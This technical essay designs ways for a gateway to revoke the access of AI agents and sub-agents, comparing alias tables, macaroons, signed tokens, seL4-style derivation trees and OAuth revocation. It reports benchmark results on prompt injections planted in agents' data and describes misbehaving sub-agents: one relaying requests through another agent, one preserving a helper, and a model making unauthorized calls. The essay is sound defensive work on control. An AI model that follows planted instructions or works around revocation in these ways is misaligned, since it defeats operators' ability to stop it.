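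A server can use the `x-mcp-header` annotation to have the client copy more arguments into headers. If the shop annotates `basket_id` with the name `Basket`, the client must send the header `Mcp-Param-Basket: gw_k3v9`. A gateway that doesn't recognize this header must forward it unchanged, and the shop will then reject the call because the header doesn't match the translated body, which contains `bsk_7`. The client may have encoded the header value in Base64 if it contained unusual characters. The simplest procedure is to check that the incoming headers match the incoming body, translate the body, and generate new headers from the translated body.

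These headers expose the real handle to every load balancer and logging system between the gateway and the server. The proposal for these headers advises server authors not to mark passwords, tokens and other sensitive parameters for copying into them. That advice should also cover handles when the server has no authentication.

### Saved request state

The string that holds a server's saved request state needs different treatment, because clients must return it unchanged. In *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, Körbächer (2026) calls it a continuation token and warns that it can act as a bearer credential if anyone who holds it can resume a privileged operation.

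The gateway can still give the agent an alias for the string. It acts as the server to the agent's client, so it may choose the string that client receives. It is also the shop's client, and it complies in that role as long as it stores the original and sends back an exact copy. The row ties the string to one session and epoch, so a different conversation under the same login can't resume the operation. The drawback is that every copy of the gateway must be able to find the stored original. Körbächer describes the choice between putting the whole state in the string and putting in a reference to state held elsewhere, and an alias turns the first into the second.

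Model Context Protocol recommends a binding to the original request, and this binding can include a digest (a short fingerprint) of the important parameters. Aliases work with this binding if the gateway translates `gw_k3v9` to `bsk_7` on both the first call and the retry, because the shop then computes both digests from the real handle.

The alias should work more than once, because the current revision of MCP cannot resume a broken response, and a client that loses its connection must send the whole request again. With a single-use alias, a dropped connection would leave the user unable to confirm a purchase. The server itself must therefore avoid executing a purchase or deletion twice.

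### Cached tool lists and resources

A gateway can show each session only the tools that session can use if each session has its own access token. Alexander's rules allow a tool list to vary with the credential on the request, but not with the connection or as a side effect of an earlier call.

The agent may keep seeing that list, and trying `checkout`, for quite some time after the cut. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), each list comes with a period during which the client may treat it as fresh, five minutes in the documentation's example. A client may also keep using an expired list if it fails to fetch a new one, and a gateway that refuses all requests from an ended session causes that failure. A notification that the list has changed makes the client's copy stale at once, but only clients that have opened a stream for these notifications receive it.

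Caching can also put an alias in the wrong conversation. A server labels each cacheable result either public, which lets anyone share it, or private, which limits sharing to requests with the same authorization. Suppose the shop offers the user's basket as a readable resource and the gateway puts `gw_k3v9` in it. If two conversations use the same access token, a client may show the second conversation the first one's copy, and the alias in it will fail. This is another reason to give each session its own token. If a public result contains an alias, the gateway should also relabel the result private. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python toolkit already defaults to private results with a lifetime of zero.

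### Callback addresses

Miller's membrane also wraps references that the agent passes in, such as the `notify` object from the basket example. In MCP the usual equivalent is a webhook URL, since servers may no longer initiate requests to the client. If the gateway forwards the agent's URL unchanged, the shop will send order updates containing real handles directly to that URL, bypassing the gateway.

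The gateway can replace the agent's address with one of its own and store the original in a table row. When the shop sends an update, the gateway checks the session and epoch, replaces any handles in the message and passes it on. After the cut, it discards the message. This lets an operator stop deliveries without the server's help, although the subscription remains until someone cancels it. The gateway should always give the same destination the same substitute address, because services such as Smithery use the address to identify which subscription the client wants to cancel.

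To handle webhooks, the gateway needs an address that outside servers can reach. Many services also sign their webhook messages, and the signature no longer matches once the gateway has replaced a handle. The gateway would have to check the original signature and add its own, and the receiver would have to accept the new one. If an agent doesn't need webhooks, it is much simpler to reject any callback address that the operator hasn't approved.

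### What existing specifications require

*Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives the most detailed rules for gateways so far. It is an individual's draft, submitted in August to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardizes internet protocols, and it has no official standing. Gaikwad examined twelve MCP proxies and gateways in early 2026 and found that no two were interchangeable without changes to the client's or server's configuration. The sample included only public, documented systems, so the finding is weak evidence about private ones.

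The draft already requires gateways to translate tool names, much as they would translate handles. If two servers both offer `create_issue`, the gateway can list the tools as `github__create_issue` and `jira__create_issue`, then remove the prefix when a call comes in. It must reject any name that doesn't map to exactly one server. But the draft doesn't extend this translation to results ("Results are not namespaced"), so a handle such as `bsk_7` would reach the agent unchanged. The closest rule to hiding handles is that gateways must not reveal a server's session identifiers, which current MCP no longer has.

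Nothing in the draft forbids a membrane, at least for gateways that read message bodies. Its policy layer may change or reject messages in both directions, and handle replacement would fit there. The draft also recommends that the gateway hold the credentials for each server and never show them to the client. The alias scheme needs this too, because an agent with the shop's token could present `bsk_7` to the shop directly. Gateways must forward a request's metadata to the server, so the host should send each agent's secret key in a separate header and not in the metadata.

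Microsoft's draft provides more of what revocation needs. It requires the gateway to intercept every call and response, to deny a call when a check breaks down, and to provide functions that revoke one session or all of an agent's sessions. But it has no table of handles, and its interfaces would have to change to support one. The function that examines a response can return altered content, so it could insert aliases, but the function that examines a call returns only a decision and a reason, so it can't put the real handle back. The draft requires the gateway to check, in order, the lists of denied, allowed and sensitive tools and then the rate limit, but not whether the session is still valid. An implementer would have to add that check for revoking a session to affect tool calls.

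## Choosing between gateway-held handles and signed tokens

An alias such as `gw_k3v9` means nothing without the gateway's table, so every call must pass through a gateway that can read that table. A signed token lists its own limits, and its signature lets a verifier confirm that nobody has altered them. The holder can give a weaker version to a sub-agent without contacting the gateway, but this makes the token harder to revoke.

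*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, recommends meaningless strings like our aliases for busy systems because a server can check them quickly. One implementation it mentions needed one table lookup for each delegation in the chain and one for the call. But a holder who wants to give someone else a string with less authority has to get it from the issuer.

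### How a macaroon works

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) introduced a token that its holder can restrict without the issuer's help. The token relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a message using a secret key. Nobody can produce the fingerprint without the key or recover the key from the fingerprint.

Suppose the shop accepted macaroons. It would start from a secret key `K` and a random number (a nonce), and each restriction, called a caveat, would add a step:

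```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "nonce 81f3")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "basket = bsk_7")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = add_item")
```

The lead agent receives the nonce, the basket caveat and `s1`. The first sub-agent should be able to add items but not check out, so the lead agent's software appends the operation caveat and computes `s2`, using `s1` as the key. It then passes the nonce, both caveats and `s2` to the sub-agent. Neither step requires contacting the shop. When the sub-agent makes a call, the shop recomputes the chain from `K`, compares the result with `s2` and checks that the call satisfies both caveats. The sub-agent could add further caveats, but to remove the operation caveat it would need `s1`, which it never received and can't compute from `s2`.

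Only the shop can verify these macaroons, because verification requires `K` and anyone with `K` could forge new ones. Biscuit tokens are similar but use public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can check them. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a public-key format for agents in which each token lists tools and the argument values they may receive. The holder must also sign every call with a private key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. Bucci and colleagues doubt that language-model agents can protect secrets, so this helps only if the agent's software keeps the private key away from the model.

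### Revoking a signed token

When an operator ends a session, its tokens don't change, so the shop recomputes the same chain and gets the same answer as before. *API Tokens*, a survey by the cloud company Fly.io, compares tokens that a server checks without a database to a cache that can go stale, and notes that such tokens give up the simplest form of revocation.

Biscuit's documentation lists revocation as a non-goal because revocation requires state outside the token. Niyikiza also leaves it out, calls the trade-off inherent in offline verification, and advises short token lifetimes. However, a misbehaving sub-agent can still place many orders before a five-minute token expires.

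The alternative is a live check, and Birgisson and colleagues suggest several, including a list of revoked macaroons and an epoch counter. A macaroon can also contain a third-party caveat, which requires fresh proof from another service. For example, the shop could require a statement from the gateway, valid for a few seconds, that `ses_41` is still live. The gateway would then revoke access by no longer issuing these statements.

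*Operationalizing Macaroons* describes a working system at Fly.io. The verifier looks up each macaroon's nonce in a database, and adding that nonce to a revocation table disables every macaroon derived from the same original. Fly.io's servers are spread around the world and connections between them often fail, so they cache verification results, and over 98% of verifications use the cache. The caches poll a feed of revocations and delete the affected entries. A cache that loses contact for too long discards everything. Revocation is fast but not instant, since a cache may accept a revoked macaroon until it next polls successfully or discards its entries.

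Revoking by nonce works for ending a whole session. If the gateway issued one macaroon per session, blocking its nonce would cut off all three agents in the basket example, because every derived macaroon has the same nonce. For the same reason, the gateway couldn't use the nonce to cut off only the second sub-agent.

In *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026), agents restrict macaroons locally, but services check every call with the central server that issued the original macaroon. Invalidating a request's identifier on that server immediately revokes every token derived for the request. Adding a restriction took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 milliseconds for the standard method of exchanging the token for a narrower one. This saving barely matters at present, because a complete request in the prototype averaged 10.8 seconds, of which the language model took about 10.

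Other proposals also involve the issuer in each delegation. In Sweeney's draft specification, *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (2026), the agent gets a signed token containing an opaque reference to a credential that the server keeps. The server must invalidate a revoked token within one second and its descendants within five. Sweeney contrasts this with Niyikiza's offline approach and accepts the extra contact with the server in exchange for quick revocation. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a similar prototype, a broker of about 160 lines of Python that issues a narrower token at each delegation and checks the signature, revocation status, sender and caveats on every tool call.

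Limits on the number of uses need live state too. If two copies of a gateway receive the same single-purchase token, each may accept it once. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) therefore pairs signed tokens with a shared store that records what agents have spent.

All this weakens the case for signed tokens at a gateway. Their main advantage is that a verifier can check them without contacting anyone, but a gateway receives every call and has to look up the session's status anyway.

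### AgentCap's tokens

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, combine signed tokens with a gateway in a research system for MCP tools. An agent proposes a tool call and declares an intent, which is a purpose such as paying a bill. A policy engine decides whether to issue a token for the call, and a separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call to the tool server. For the second sub-agent's checkout, the token might contain these fields:

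```
token:           tok_52
agent:           sub-agent 2
action:          write
resource:        shop/orders
intent:          buy_products
session:         ses_41
trust score:     0.8
issued:          14:02:10
expires:         14:02:40
call budget:     1
prerequisites:   view_basket
exclusions:      financial_write
audit record:    aud_318
```

The trust score falls when the agent behaves suspiciously. The exclusions name groups of permissions that the policy forbids one session to hold together. The policy engine issues the token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

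1. The agent is not in a sandbox.
2. The policy's catalog contains the requested capability.
3. Protected arguments have an acceptable source.
4. The policy allows the declared intent for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds valid tokens from the same session for all prerequisites.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination.

The source check guards against instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or message. The policy's author marks certain arguments as protected, such as the recipient of a payment. The engine refuses the call if the proposed recipient appears only in untrusted text, but the call can go ahead if the user's request also names that recipient. The intent check is weaker because the model supplies the intent. It mainly prevents an agent from using a token for a purpose other than the one it was issued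 for.

The signature proves only that the policy engine issued the token with these contents. The gateway must also check that the token has not expired, that the agent presenting it is the one named in it, and that the call matches its action and resource. It then checks that the token has not been revoked and has calls left in its budget. These last two checks make AgentCap rely on live state, just as an alias table does.

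### AgentCap's delegation rule

An agent can sign a child token for another agent in the same session. With a prime marking the child's values, the token must satisfy:

```
action'   = action
resource' = resource
budget'   ≤ budget
expiry'   ≤ expiry
depth'    < depth
```

Depth is the number of further delegations allowed. It falls at each step, so every chain must end. To verify a child token, the gateway follows the chain back to the token that the policy engine issued, checking the signature, limits and revocation status at each link. Revoking a parent therefore disables all its descendants.

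AgentCap requires a delegated token to cover the same resource as its parent, so an agent can't delegate access to only part of a resource. If the lead agent's token covers all the user's baskets, the agent can't share `bsk_7` alone. It has to share all the baskets, or the sub-agent has to request its own token from the policy engine, which helps only if the policy defines a single basket as a resource. Niyikiza's tokens can be narrowed by tool and argument, and Schrock lets a child token cover a subset of its parent's actions. The verifier then has to decide whether one scope lies inside another, which AgentCap's rule avoids. This can be difficult, and Schrock requires the verifier to refuse when it can't tell.

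The budget rule compares each child only with its parent, so by itself it would let a parent with a budget of three calls give three to each of two sub-agents. Schrock prevents this by deducting each child's allocation from the parent's balance.

### AgentCap's benchmark results

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks in which an attacker plants instructions in the data an agent reads. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, with 97 clean tasks and 949 attacked cases. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, and Suresh and Gao built 51 clean ones from its 17 user tasks. They ran each model with and without AgentCap on the same tasks and attacks, using policies they had fixed beforehand.

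| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack | Fall in clean-task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% to 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% to 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% to 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% to 65.37% | 5.9 points |

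The reductions in attack success are large, but each figure comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown. AgentCap also did better on AgentDojo than Progent, a system in which the model writes its own policies. With GPT-4o, agents completed 78.35% of clean tasks under AgentCap and 68.04% under Progent, whose policies often allowed only argument values that the model had anticipated.

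Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o aimed only to make the model write certain text, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or values from fields that it hadn't labeled as untrusted. AgentCap is therefore only as good as its policies, and the benchmarks made those easier to write. For AgentDojo, Suresh and Gao worked from descriptions of the user tasks, and for InjecAgent they had a list matching each task to its legitimate tool. Operators of a general-purpose agent rarely know this much about its tasks in advance.

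These results measure authorization as a whole, not revocation alone. Some attacks may have failed because earlier refusals had lowered the agent's trust score and triggered revocation, but the results don't count these separately from calls that the policy engine would have refused anyway. In smaller tests of individual mechanisms, AgentCap blocked all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Those tests are more relevant to a membrane, but they still don't show how soon an agent loses access after revocation.

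### Handles returned by permitted calls

Revoking per-call tokens doesn't invalidate the identifiers that earlier calls returned. Suppose the policy engine permits `create_basket` and the shop returns `bsk_7`. AgentCap can label that value as trusted or untrusted, but it doesn't replace the value with an alias. If an operator revokes every token in the session, none of the three agents can use the basket. But if the user then pastes `bsk_7` into a new conversation, the agent there can request a new token for `add_item`. The engine may well approve the call, because the identifier comes from the user's own message, which counts as a trusted source.

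The caretaker had the same fault when it returned the job without a forwarder. AgentCap's new token at least requires a fresh policy decision, so the new agent can't exceed its own permissions. But this doesn't meet the goal of making a handle from an ended session stop working everywhere.

The two representations can work together because they suit different parts of the system. The secret key that the host attaches to each agent's requests could be a macaroon, which would let the host derive a restricted key for a sub-agent without contacting the gateway. Handles, however, should be short because the model has to read and copy them. In Veski and colleagues' tests, a token grew from about 0.6 kilobytes with one added restriction to 2.1 kilobytes with ten, which is a lot of random-looking text for a model to reproduce exactly.

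A gateway could also avoid storing a table row for each handle by encrypting the real handle, session and epoch inside the alias. On each call, it would decrypt the alias and compare the epoch with the session record. The encryption would always have to give the same alias for the same contents. The gateway would also lose the list of handles it uses to clean up after a session and to find known handles in text.

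Signed tokens have a clearer advantage when work crosses organizations. Suppose a sub-agent asks a delivery company's agent to change an order at the shop. The delivery company must send its calls through the user's gateway if it holds aliases, but with a public-key token it can call the shop directly, provided that the shop trusts the issuer. The operator then depends on the shop to check for revocation. Expiry times keep those checks manageable because a verifier can delete its record of a revoked delegation once the delegation has expired, as Bucci and colleagues note.

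The table compares these designs with the membrane between objects in a program. The column for signed tokens assumes that no gateway also replaces handles.

| | Language-level membrane | Gateway alias table | Signed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of revocation | From the next call, or slightly later if revocation is asynchronous | From the next call, once every copy of the gateway has the new epoch | From the next call with a live check; after a short delay with cached checks; otherwise at expiry |
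| Reach across organizations | Only programs that use the same object system | Any tool server behind the gateway; outside agents must call through it | Macaroons need the issuing service to verify them; public-key tokens work wherever a verifier trusts the issuer |
| State to be kept | One switch per membrane, plus the forwarders | A session record and a row for each handle | Keys, revoked identifiers until they expire, and a count of uses where a budget applies |
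| Coverage of returned handles | Every object reference, automatically | Every handle field in the catalog | None, unless the issuer creates a new token for each handle |

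## Withdrawing authority from sub-agents

Raising a session's epoch stops all three agents at once. In the basket example, the operator objects only to the second sub-agent, and stopping the first would waste its work. To withdraw one agent's access and any access it passed on, the gateway needs a record of who gave what to whom. Capability-based operating systems need the same record, because one program can copy a capability to a second, which can copy it to a third.

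### The derivation tree in seL4

seL4 is an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of C, with machine-checked proofs that the code follows its specification. It keeps capabilities in slots that programs can't edit directly. A program refers to a capability by the address of a slot in its own space, so sending that address to another program conveys nothing. The kernel has to transfer the capability itself.

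When a program copies a capability, or "mints" a version with fewer rights, the kernel normally records the new one as a child of the old in its capability derivation tree. New objects are children of the capability to the memory that holds them. The `revoke` operation deletes all the descendants of a capability, whichever programs hold them, but leaves the capability itself. A server can use `revoke` to become the sole holder of something it lent out. If this deletes the last capability to an object, the kernel destroys the object.

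Most capabilities in the tree allow only one level of copies, so a copy of a copy becomes a sibling of the copy it was made from. Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's developers, explained on the project's mailing list that the owner of the original can revoke every copy in the system, but the owner of a copy can revoke only that copy. If the basket were an ordinary seL4 object and the second sub-agent passed it to a helper, the lead agent could either revoke everyone's access or delete only the second sub-agent's copy, which would leave the helper with access.

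An early prototype had allowed 128 levels of derived capabilities, and Jones (2015), in *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities?*, asked why the developers had dropped them. Klein replied that some capabilities had no spare bits for recording depth, and that nobody had yet found a design that needed deep levels for ordinary objects. He added that the team wasn't particularly happy with the result. Gernot Heiser (2015) objected that the limit stops one program from transparently standing in for another, because a copied capability, unlike the original, can't have children. Agents that start other agents are the kind of design that needs deep levels, so a gateway should allow any depth.

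Revocation in seL4 can also take a long time. The formal specification, General Dynamics C4 Systems' *CSpace* (2014), defines it as a loop, which in simplified form is:

```
function revoke(cap):
    while cap has descendants:
        delete one descendant
```

The loop looks up the descendants again after each deletion, so it also catches copies made in the meantime. Klein and colleagues (2014) explain that most seL4 operations are short enough to finish without interruption, but revocation's running time has either no bound or a very large one. The kernel runs with interrupts mostly disabled, so a long revocation would delay its response to hardware. It therefore checks for waiting interrupts at chosen points, handles them and restarts the revocation, which continues with whatever is left. Blackham, Shi and Heiser (2012), in *Improving Interrupt Response Time in a Verifiable Protected Microkernel*,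 reduced the worst-case time across all system calls from 3,851 to 332 microseconds, partly by adding such points.

Each step leaves the kernel in a consistent state, but some descendants still work partway through a revocation. A revocation can also stop permanently if it deletes the program carrying it out, or the storage that holds the capability being revoked. According to the manual, system designers should prevent both cases. In an agent system, the gateway should therefore carry out revocations itself, even when the lead agent requests them.

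### Rescinding access in KeyKOS and EROS

Key Logic's *KeyKOS Architecture* (1990) describes KeyKOS, a microkernel-based system that ran its first production applications in 1983. Neither KeyKOS nor its successor, EROS, needed a derivation tree to withdraw access.

One method was to share access through a forwarder, called a caretaker, which the giver could destroy to revoke that access. The giver had to set up the caretaker before sharing, and needed one for each recipient to revoke their access individually.

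The other method was to destroy the object. Each object had an allocation count, and a stored capability was valid only while that count stayed the same as when the system issued it. Raising the count invalidated all stored capabilities to the object without a search, just as raising an epoch does at the gateway. For objects in memory, the system invalidated an entry in an indirection table and cleaned up later. Programs got their storage from allocators called space banks, and destroying a bank could destroy everything allocated from it. A parent that gave a child program a separate bank could therefore remove whatever the child had built without knowing what it was.

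Giving each sub-agent its own browser server would work like a space bank, since stopping the second sub-agent's server would close `brw_2` but not `brw_1`. This method doesn't suit the basket, because destroying `bsk_7` would also take it away from the first sub-agent.

### A tree of grants at the gateway

The alias table can hold a derivation tree if each row becomes a grant to one agent. Continuing the gateway design, which no published system implements, the rows for the example would be:

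| Grant | Alias | Real handle | Holder | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | `gw_k3v9` | `bsk_7` | lead | none |
| g2 | `gw_k3v9` | `bsk_7` | sub-agent 1 | g1 |
| g3 | `gw_k3v9` | `bsk_7` | sub-agent 2 | g1 |
| g4 | `gw_r4we` | `brw_1` | sub-agent 1 | none |
| g5 | `gw_v5nc` | `brw_2` | sub-agent 2 | none |
| g6 | `gw_p8tz` | `tsk_9` | sub-agent 2 | g3 |

All three agents use the same alias for the basket, so they can still tell they are discussing the same one. But the gateway now looks for a row that matches both the alias and the caller. Each row can have its own list of permitted operations, no longer than its parent's, so the first sub-agent could have `add_item` without `checkout`.

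The gateway can't detect when the lead agent pastes `gw_k3v9` into a sub-agent's instructions, so the host has to report it. When the host starts a sub-agent, it could send the instructions to the gateway, which would search them for the lead agent's aliases and add a child row for each one it finds. This would also share any alias that the lead agent mentioned only in passing. A stricter host would ask the lead agent to list the aliases to share.

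The validity check follows a grant back to its origin:

```
function is_valid(grant):
    while grant is not none:
        if grant.revoked: return false
        if grant.epoch != grant.holder.epoch: return false
        grant = grant.parent
    return true

function cut(agent):
    for a in agent and all agents started beneath it:
        a.status = "ended"
        a.epoch = a.epoch + 1
```

Each agent now has its own epoch in addition to the session's. Setting `revoked` on a grant withdraws that handle from its holder and from every agent that got it through that holder. Calling `cut` withdraws every handle an agent holds or has passed on, and the gateway refuses further calls made with that agent's key.

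### Walking the tree or checking ancestors

The gateway could instead copy seL4 and mark every descendant at the moment of revocation. Each call would then need to look only at the caller's own row. The costs fall in different places:

| | Walk the subtree at revocation | Check ancestors at each call |
|---|---|---|
| Work to revoke a grant with *s* rows in its subtree | *s* updates | One update |
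| Work per call for a handle at depth *d* | One row | Up to *d* rows |
| When the last descendant stops working | After the last update | Immediately |

Walking the tree often takes less work in total than checking ancestors. In a session with 400 calls, each using one handle at depth 3, checking ancestors reads up to 800 additional rows, while marking a subtree of 50 rows takes 50 updates. But the reads are spread over the whole session, and the updates come just when an agent is misbehaving. During a walk, an agent can keep using rows that the gateway hasn't reached, and can create new ones that prolong the walk. AgentCap's gateway does the extra work of checking ancestors when it follows delegated tokens back to their issuer.

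In KeyKOS, a program drew processor time from a meter that might have ancestors, and it stopped if that meter or any ancestor reached zero. A participant in the mailing-list thread *Questions about KeyKOS* recalled that this check took constant time regardless of the number of meters. A gateway could come close to this by counting the session's revocations. After checking a grant's ancestors, it would store the count with the grant and skip the check until the session's count changed. To be safe, the gateway must read the count it stores before checking the ancestors, and a revocation must change the epoch or the `revoked` mark before raising the count.

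It is probably best to check ancestors when deciding access and to walk the tree afterwards for cleanup. The gateway uses the walk to find which browsers to close and which jobs to ask the server to cancel, and the walk doesn't need to be fast for this.

### Cutting one agent and keeping another

Suppose the operator cuts off the second sub-agent. Its epoch rises, so g3, g5 and g6 fail, as would any grant it had given to a helper. The first sub-agent can keep shopping because its grants, g2 and g4, don't descend from any of the second's grants. Someone will have to remove anything the second sub-agent already put in the basket. The checkout behind `tsk_9` may still be running, although no agent can now check its status.

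If the operator later decides that the second sub-agent did nothing wrong, the lead agent has to grant it the basket again. The old grants stay invalid because the epoch never returns to its earlier value. Clearing a `revoked` mark would be riskier because that would also restore every grant beneath the mark, including some the operator may have forgotten.

Cutting off the lead agent stops everything in the example. Both sub-agents stop because they started beneath it, and their browsers stop too, although the lead agent never had access to either browser. The session is still live, so the host can start a new lead agent, which can find the basket by listing the user's baskets. Stopping everything is harsh if the lead agent merely crashed while its sub-agents were doing useful work.

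In the third case, the second sub-agent writes to the first before the cut: "The shoes are open in `gw_v5nc`, please finish there." If any agent in the session could use any alias, the first sub-agent could take over the browser, and disabling the second one's key wouldn't stop it. With grants bound to a holder, the first sub-agent's call fails even before the cut, because that sub-agent has no row for `gw_v5nc`. The alias behaves like a slot address in seL4.

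To hand over the browser properly, the second sub-agent must ask the gateway to give the first a grant beneath g5. The first sub-agent can then use the browser until the second is cut off, which may happen while the first is halfway through a form. A smaller problem is that models will habitually paste aliases into messages, and each one leads to a failed call, a request for access and a second attempt.

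The gateway could remove most of this friction by treating the first failed call as a request for a grant. When the first sub-agent presented `gw_v5nc`, the gateway would automatically create the grant beneath g5. The tree would remain correct, so later revocation would still work. However, any agent in the session that saw an alias could use it, and the lead agent could no longer restrict checkout to one sub-agent. This seems acceptable for browsers and notes but not for payments.

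Binding an alias to a holder doesn't stop an agent from asking another agent to act for it. The second sub-agent can write "please add six pairs of boots", and the first may do it with its own valid grant. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the second sub-agent has no permission but still has some authority. To remove that authority, the host also has to stop delivering the second sub-agent's messages.

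### Two grants for the same basket

Suppose the second sub-agent also shares the basket with the first, which already has access from the lead agent. The first sub-agent then holds g2, beneath g1, and a new grant g7, beneath g3. After the second sub-agent is gone, g7 fails but g2 still works, so the first sub-agent should keep its access to the basket. The gateway must therefore store both grants and accept a call if either is valid. If it stored only one parent per agent and replaced g1 with g3, the first sub-agent would lose the access that the lead agent gave it directly.

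Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this point in *ResidualAuth*. Two histories of grants can agree on everyone's permissions and on who can reach whom through a chain of grants, yet require opposite decisions after the same revocation. In the example, the first sub-agent can use the basket whether it has both grants or only g7. The difference appears only when the operator cuts off the second sub-agent.

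The proof starts with a chain in which the root authority grants access to one agent, which grants it to the next, and so on. Adding shortcuts, such as a direct grant from the first agent to the third, doesn't change who can reach whom. With *N* agents there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, each present or absent, and for each one there is some series of later revocations whose outcome depends on whether it was present. At least 2 to the power *N*(*N* − 1)/2 different histories therefore produce the same list of current permissions.

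Although this number is large, recording which history occurred takes only one bit per shortcut, or 45 bits for ten agents. Choi and colleagues show that the memory needed for each right grows in proportion to *N* without revocation and to *N*² with it. Allowing each agent only one grantor per right reduces this to about *N* log *N*, but the system then cannot represent a second source of access, and a gateway does not need to save memory this way.

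For the same reason, two agents can't keep each other's access alive. If the first sub-agent grants the basket back to the second, the new row's chain of parents, like every other, ends at the original grant. Revoking the original grant ends both agents' access.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could keep track of grants on their own, using pairs of invented histories that called for opposite answers. A model scored only if it got both right. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs when it could read the full history, but none when it had only a 256-token summary, which was identical for both histories in a pair. In another test, Qwen and Gemma models updated a 1,024-token memory as events arrived. They solved 57 and 61 of 96 pairs this way, even though an exact record would have fitted in the memory. When they were given that record, they solved 94 and 88.

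In another test, of enforcement, a Qwen model made eight unauthorized attempts in 128 episodes when the system treated authorization as advice, and all eight took effect. In a separate run, a gate checked each proposal against the record, and none of the model's eight unauthorized attempts took effect. These numbers are small, and a gate with a correct record would block such attempts almost by definition. Still, the memory results are a good reason not to rely on the lead agent to remember what its sub-agents hold.

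### Full and selective revocation

With a tree, the gateway can offer either the full revocation that Kris Kowal emphasizes or the selective revocation that Miller prefers. Kowal and Miller were discussing the user interface of Endo, a capability system for JavaScript, in a mailing-list thread that Karp started. Miller expected full revocation to arrive there soon and selective revocation much later.

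Kowal replied that full and selective revocation would both come soon. Endo's users give their references local names, and deleting one name may not revoke anything, because other names can keep the same reference alive. The interface would list every name that leads to the reference, and the user could click "delete all" for full revocation or delete chosen entries for selective revocation.

Full revocation avoids the difficult decision of which entries are safe to keep. *Question about a capability pattern* (Karp, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with an example. Alice, a vice president, delegates to Bob, a manager, who delegates to his staff. When Bob leaves the company, revoking everything he delegated disrupts the department, but keeping his delegations may leave access with a "sock puppet", an account that looks like a colleague's but belongs to Bob. A proxy between Bob and the resources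 doesn't help, because Bob must be able to tell the proxy whom to serve.

Bakul Shah suggested delegating to roles instead of people. A sock puppet in a legitimate role would then be a hiring problem. Pierre Thierry pointed out that if the staff could easily regain access after a full revocation, so could the sock puppet. He proposed keeping Bob's delegations inside Bob's membrane by default. Once another department verified a recipient, the recipient's access would move to its own membrane and survive Bob's departure.

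The gateway can keep a sub-agent's helper running after the sub-agent loses its authority by changing the parent of the helper's grants. Suppose the second sub-agent has started a helper that is halfway through a useful price comparison. The host can move the helper and its grants beneath the lead agent before revoking the second sub-agent's authority. The new parent must already have at least the same rights as the helper. No agent should be able to order the move, because a misbehaving sub-agent could use it to preserve a helper it controls.

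Full revocation is the better default for agents that misbehave. Replacing a department's access takes days of work, but a lead agent can start a fresh helper in seconds. A compromised agent may also have written its helper's instructions, so the helper is suspect even if all its calls so far look normal. Selective revocation makes more sense when an agent has finished or crashed.

Some systems may not need a tree. On the seL4 mailing list, Burtsev (2025) asked whether anyone really relied on fine-grained revocation when they could terminate whole processes. Terminating an agent doesn't withdraw what it has already given to others. But if only the lead agent may start sub-agents, and sub-agents may not share anything with one another, a sub-agent has nobody to give anything to, so disabling its key is enough.

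## Keeping OAuth tokens from outliving the session

Disabling an agent's key stops its calls at the gateway but doesn't affect credentials that other services issued, such as the shop's access token in the session record. Anyone with a copy of that token can call the shop directly. Most such credentials follow OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password.

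### Access tokens and refresh tokens

OAuth separates the server that issues tokens from the server that accepts them. When the user approves the gateway's access to the shop, the shop's authorization server issues an access token. The gateway attaches the token to each call to the shop's MCP server, the resource server in OAuth terms. Access tokens usually expire within minutes or hours, so the authorization server may also issue a refresh token. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the gateway uses it only to get new access tokens without asking the user again.

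Some access tokens are meaningless strings that refer to a record at the authorization server. Others are self-contained, listing the user, permitted scope, intended server and expiry time under the issuer's signature. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) explains how this choice affects revocation. A resource server has to check a meaningless string with the authorization server on every call, so the authorization server can refuse a revoked one. A resource server can verify a self-contained token alone, as with the signed capability tokens discussed earlier, so the revocation may never reach it.

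### Why a revoked token still works

Suppose the shop uses self-contained tokens and the operator ends `ses_41`.

1. The gateway raises the session's epoch. Nothing in OAuth connects that counter to the shop's token, so the token stays valid.
2. The gateway sends the token to the authorization server's revocation endpoint. The authorization server confirms that it issued the token to this gateway and marks it as revoked.
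3. Someone presents a copy of the token to the shop's MCP server. The server checks the signature, the expiry time and the intended audience. None of these has changed, so it accepts the call.
4. The shop's server had earlier traded the token for a second one, which it uses to call a warehouse. The warehouse accepts the second token until that token expires.

If the user merely logs out or closes the chat, step 2 happens only if the application sends the request.

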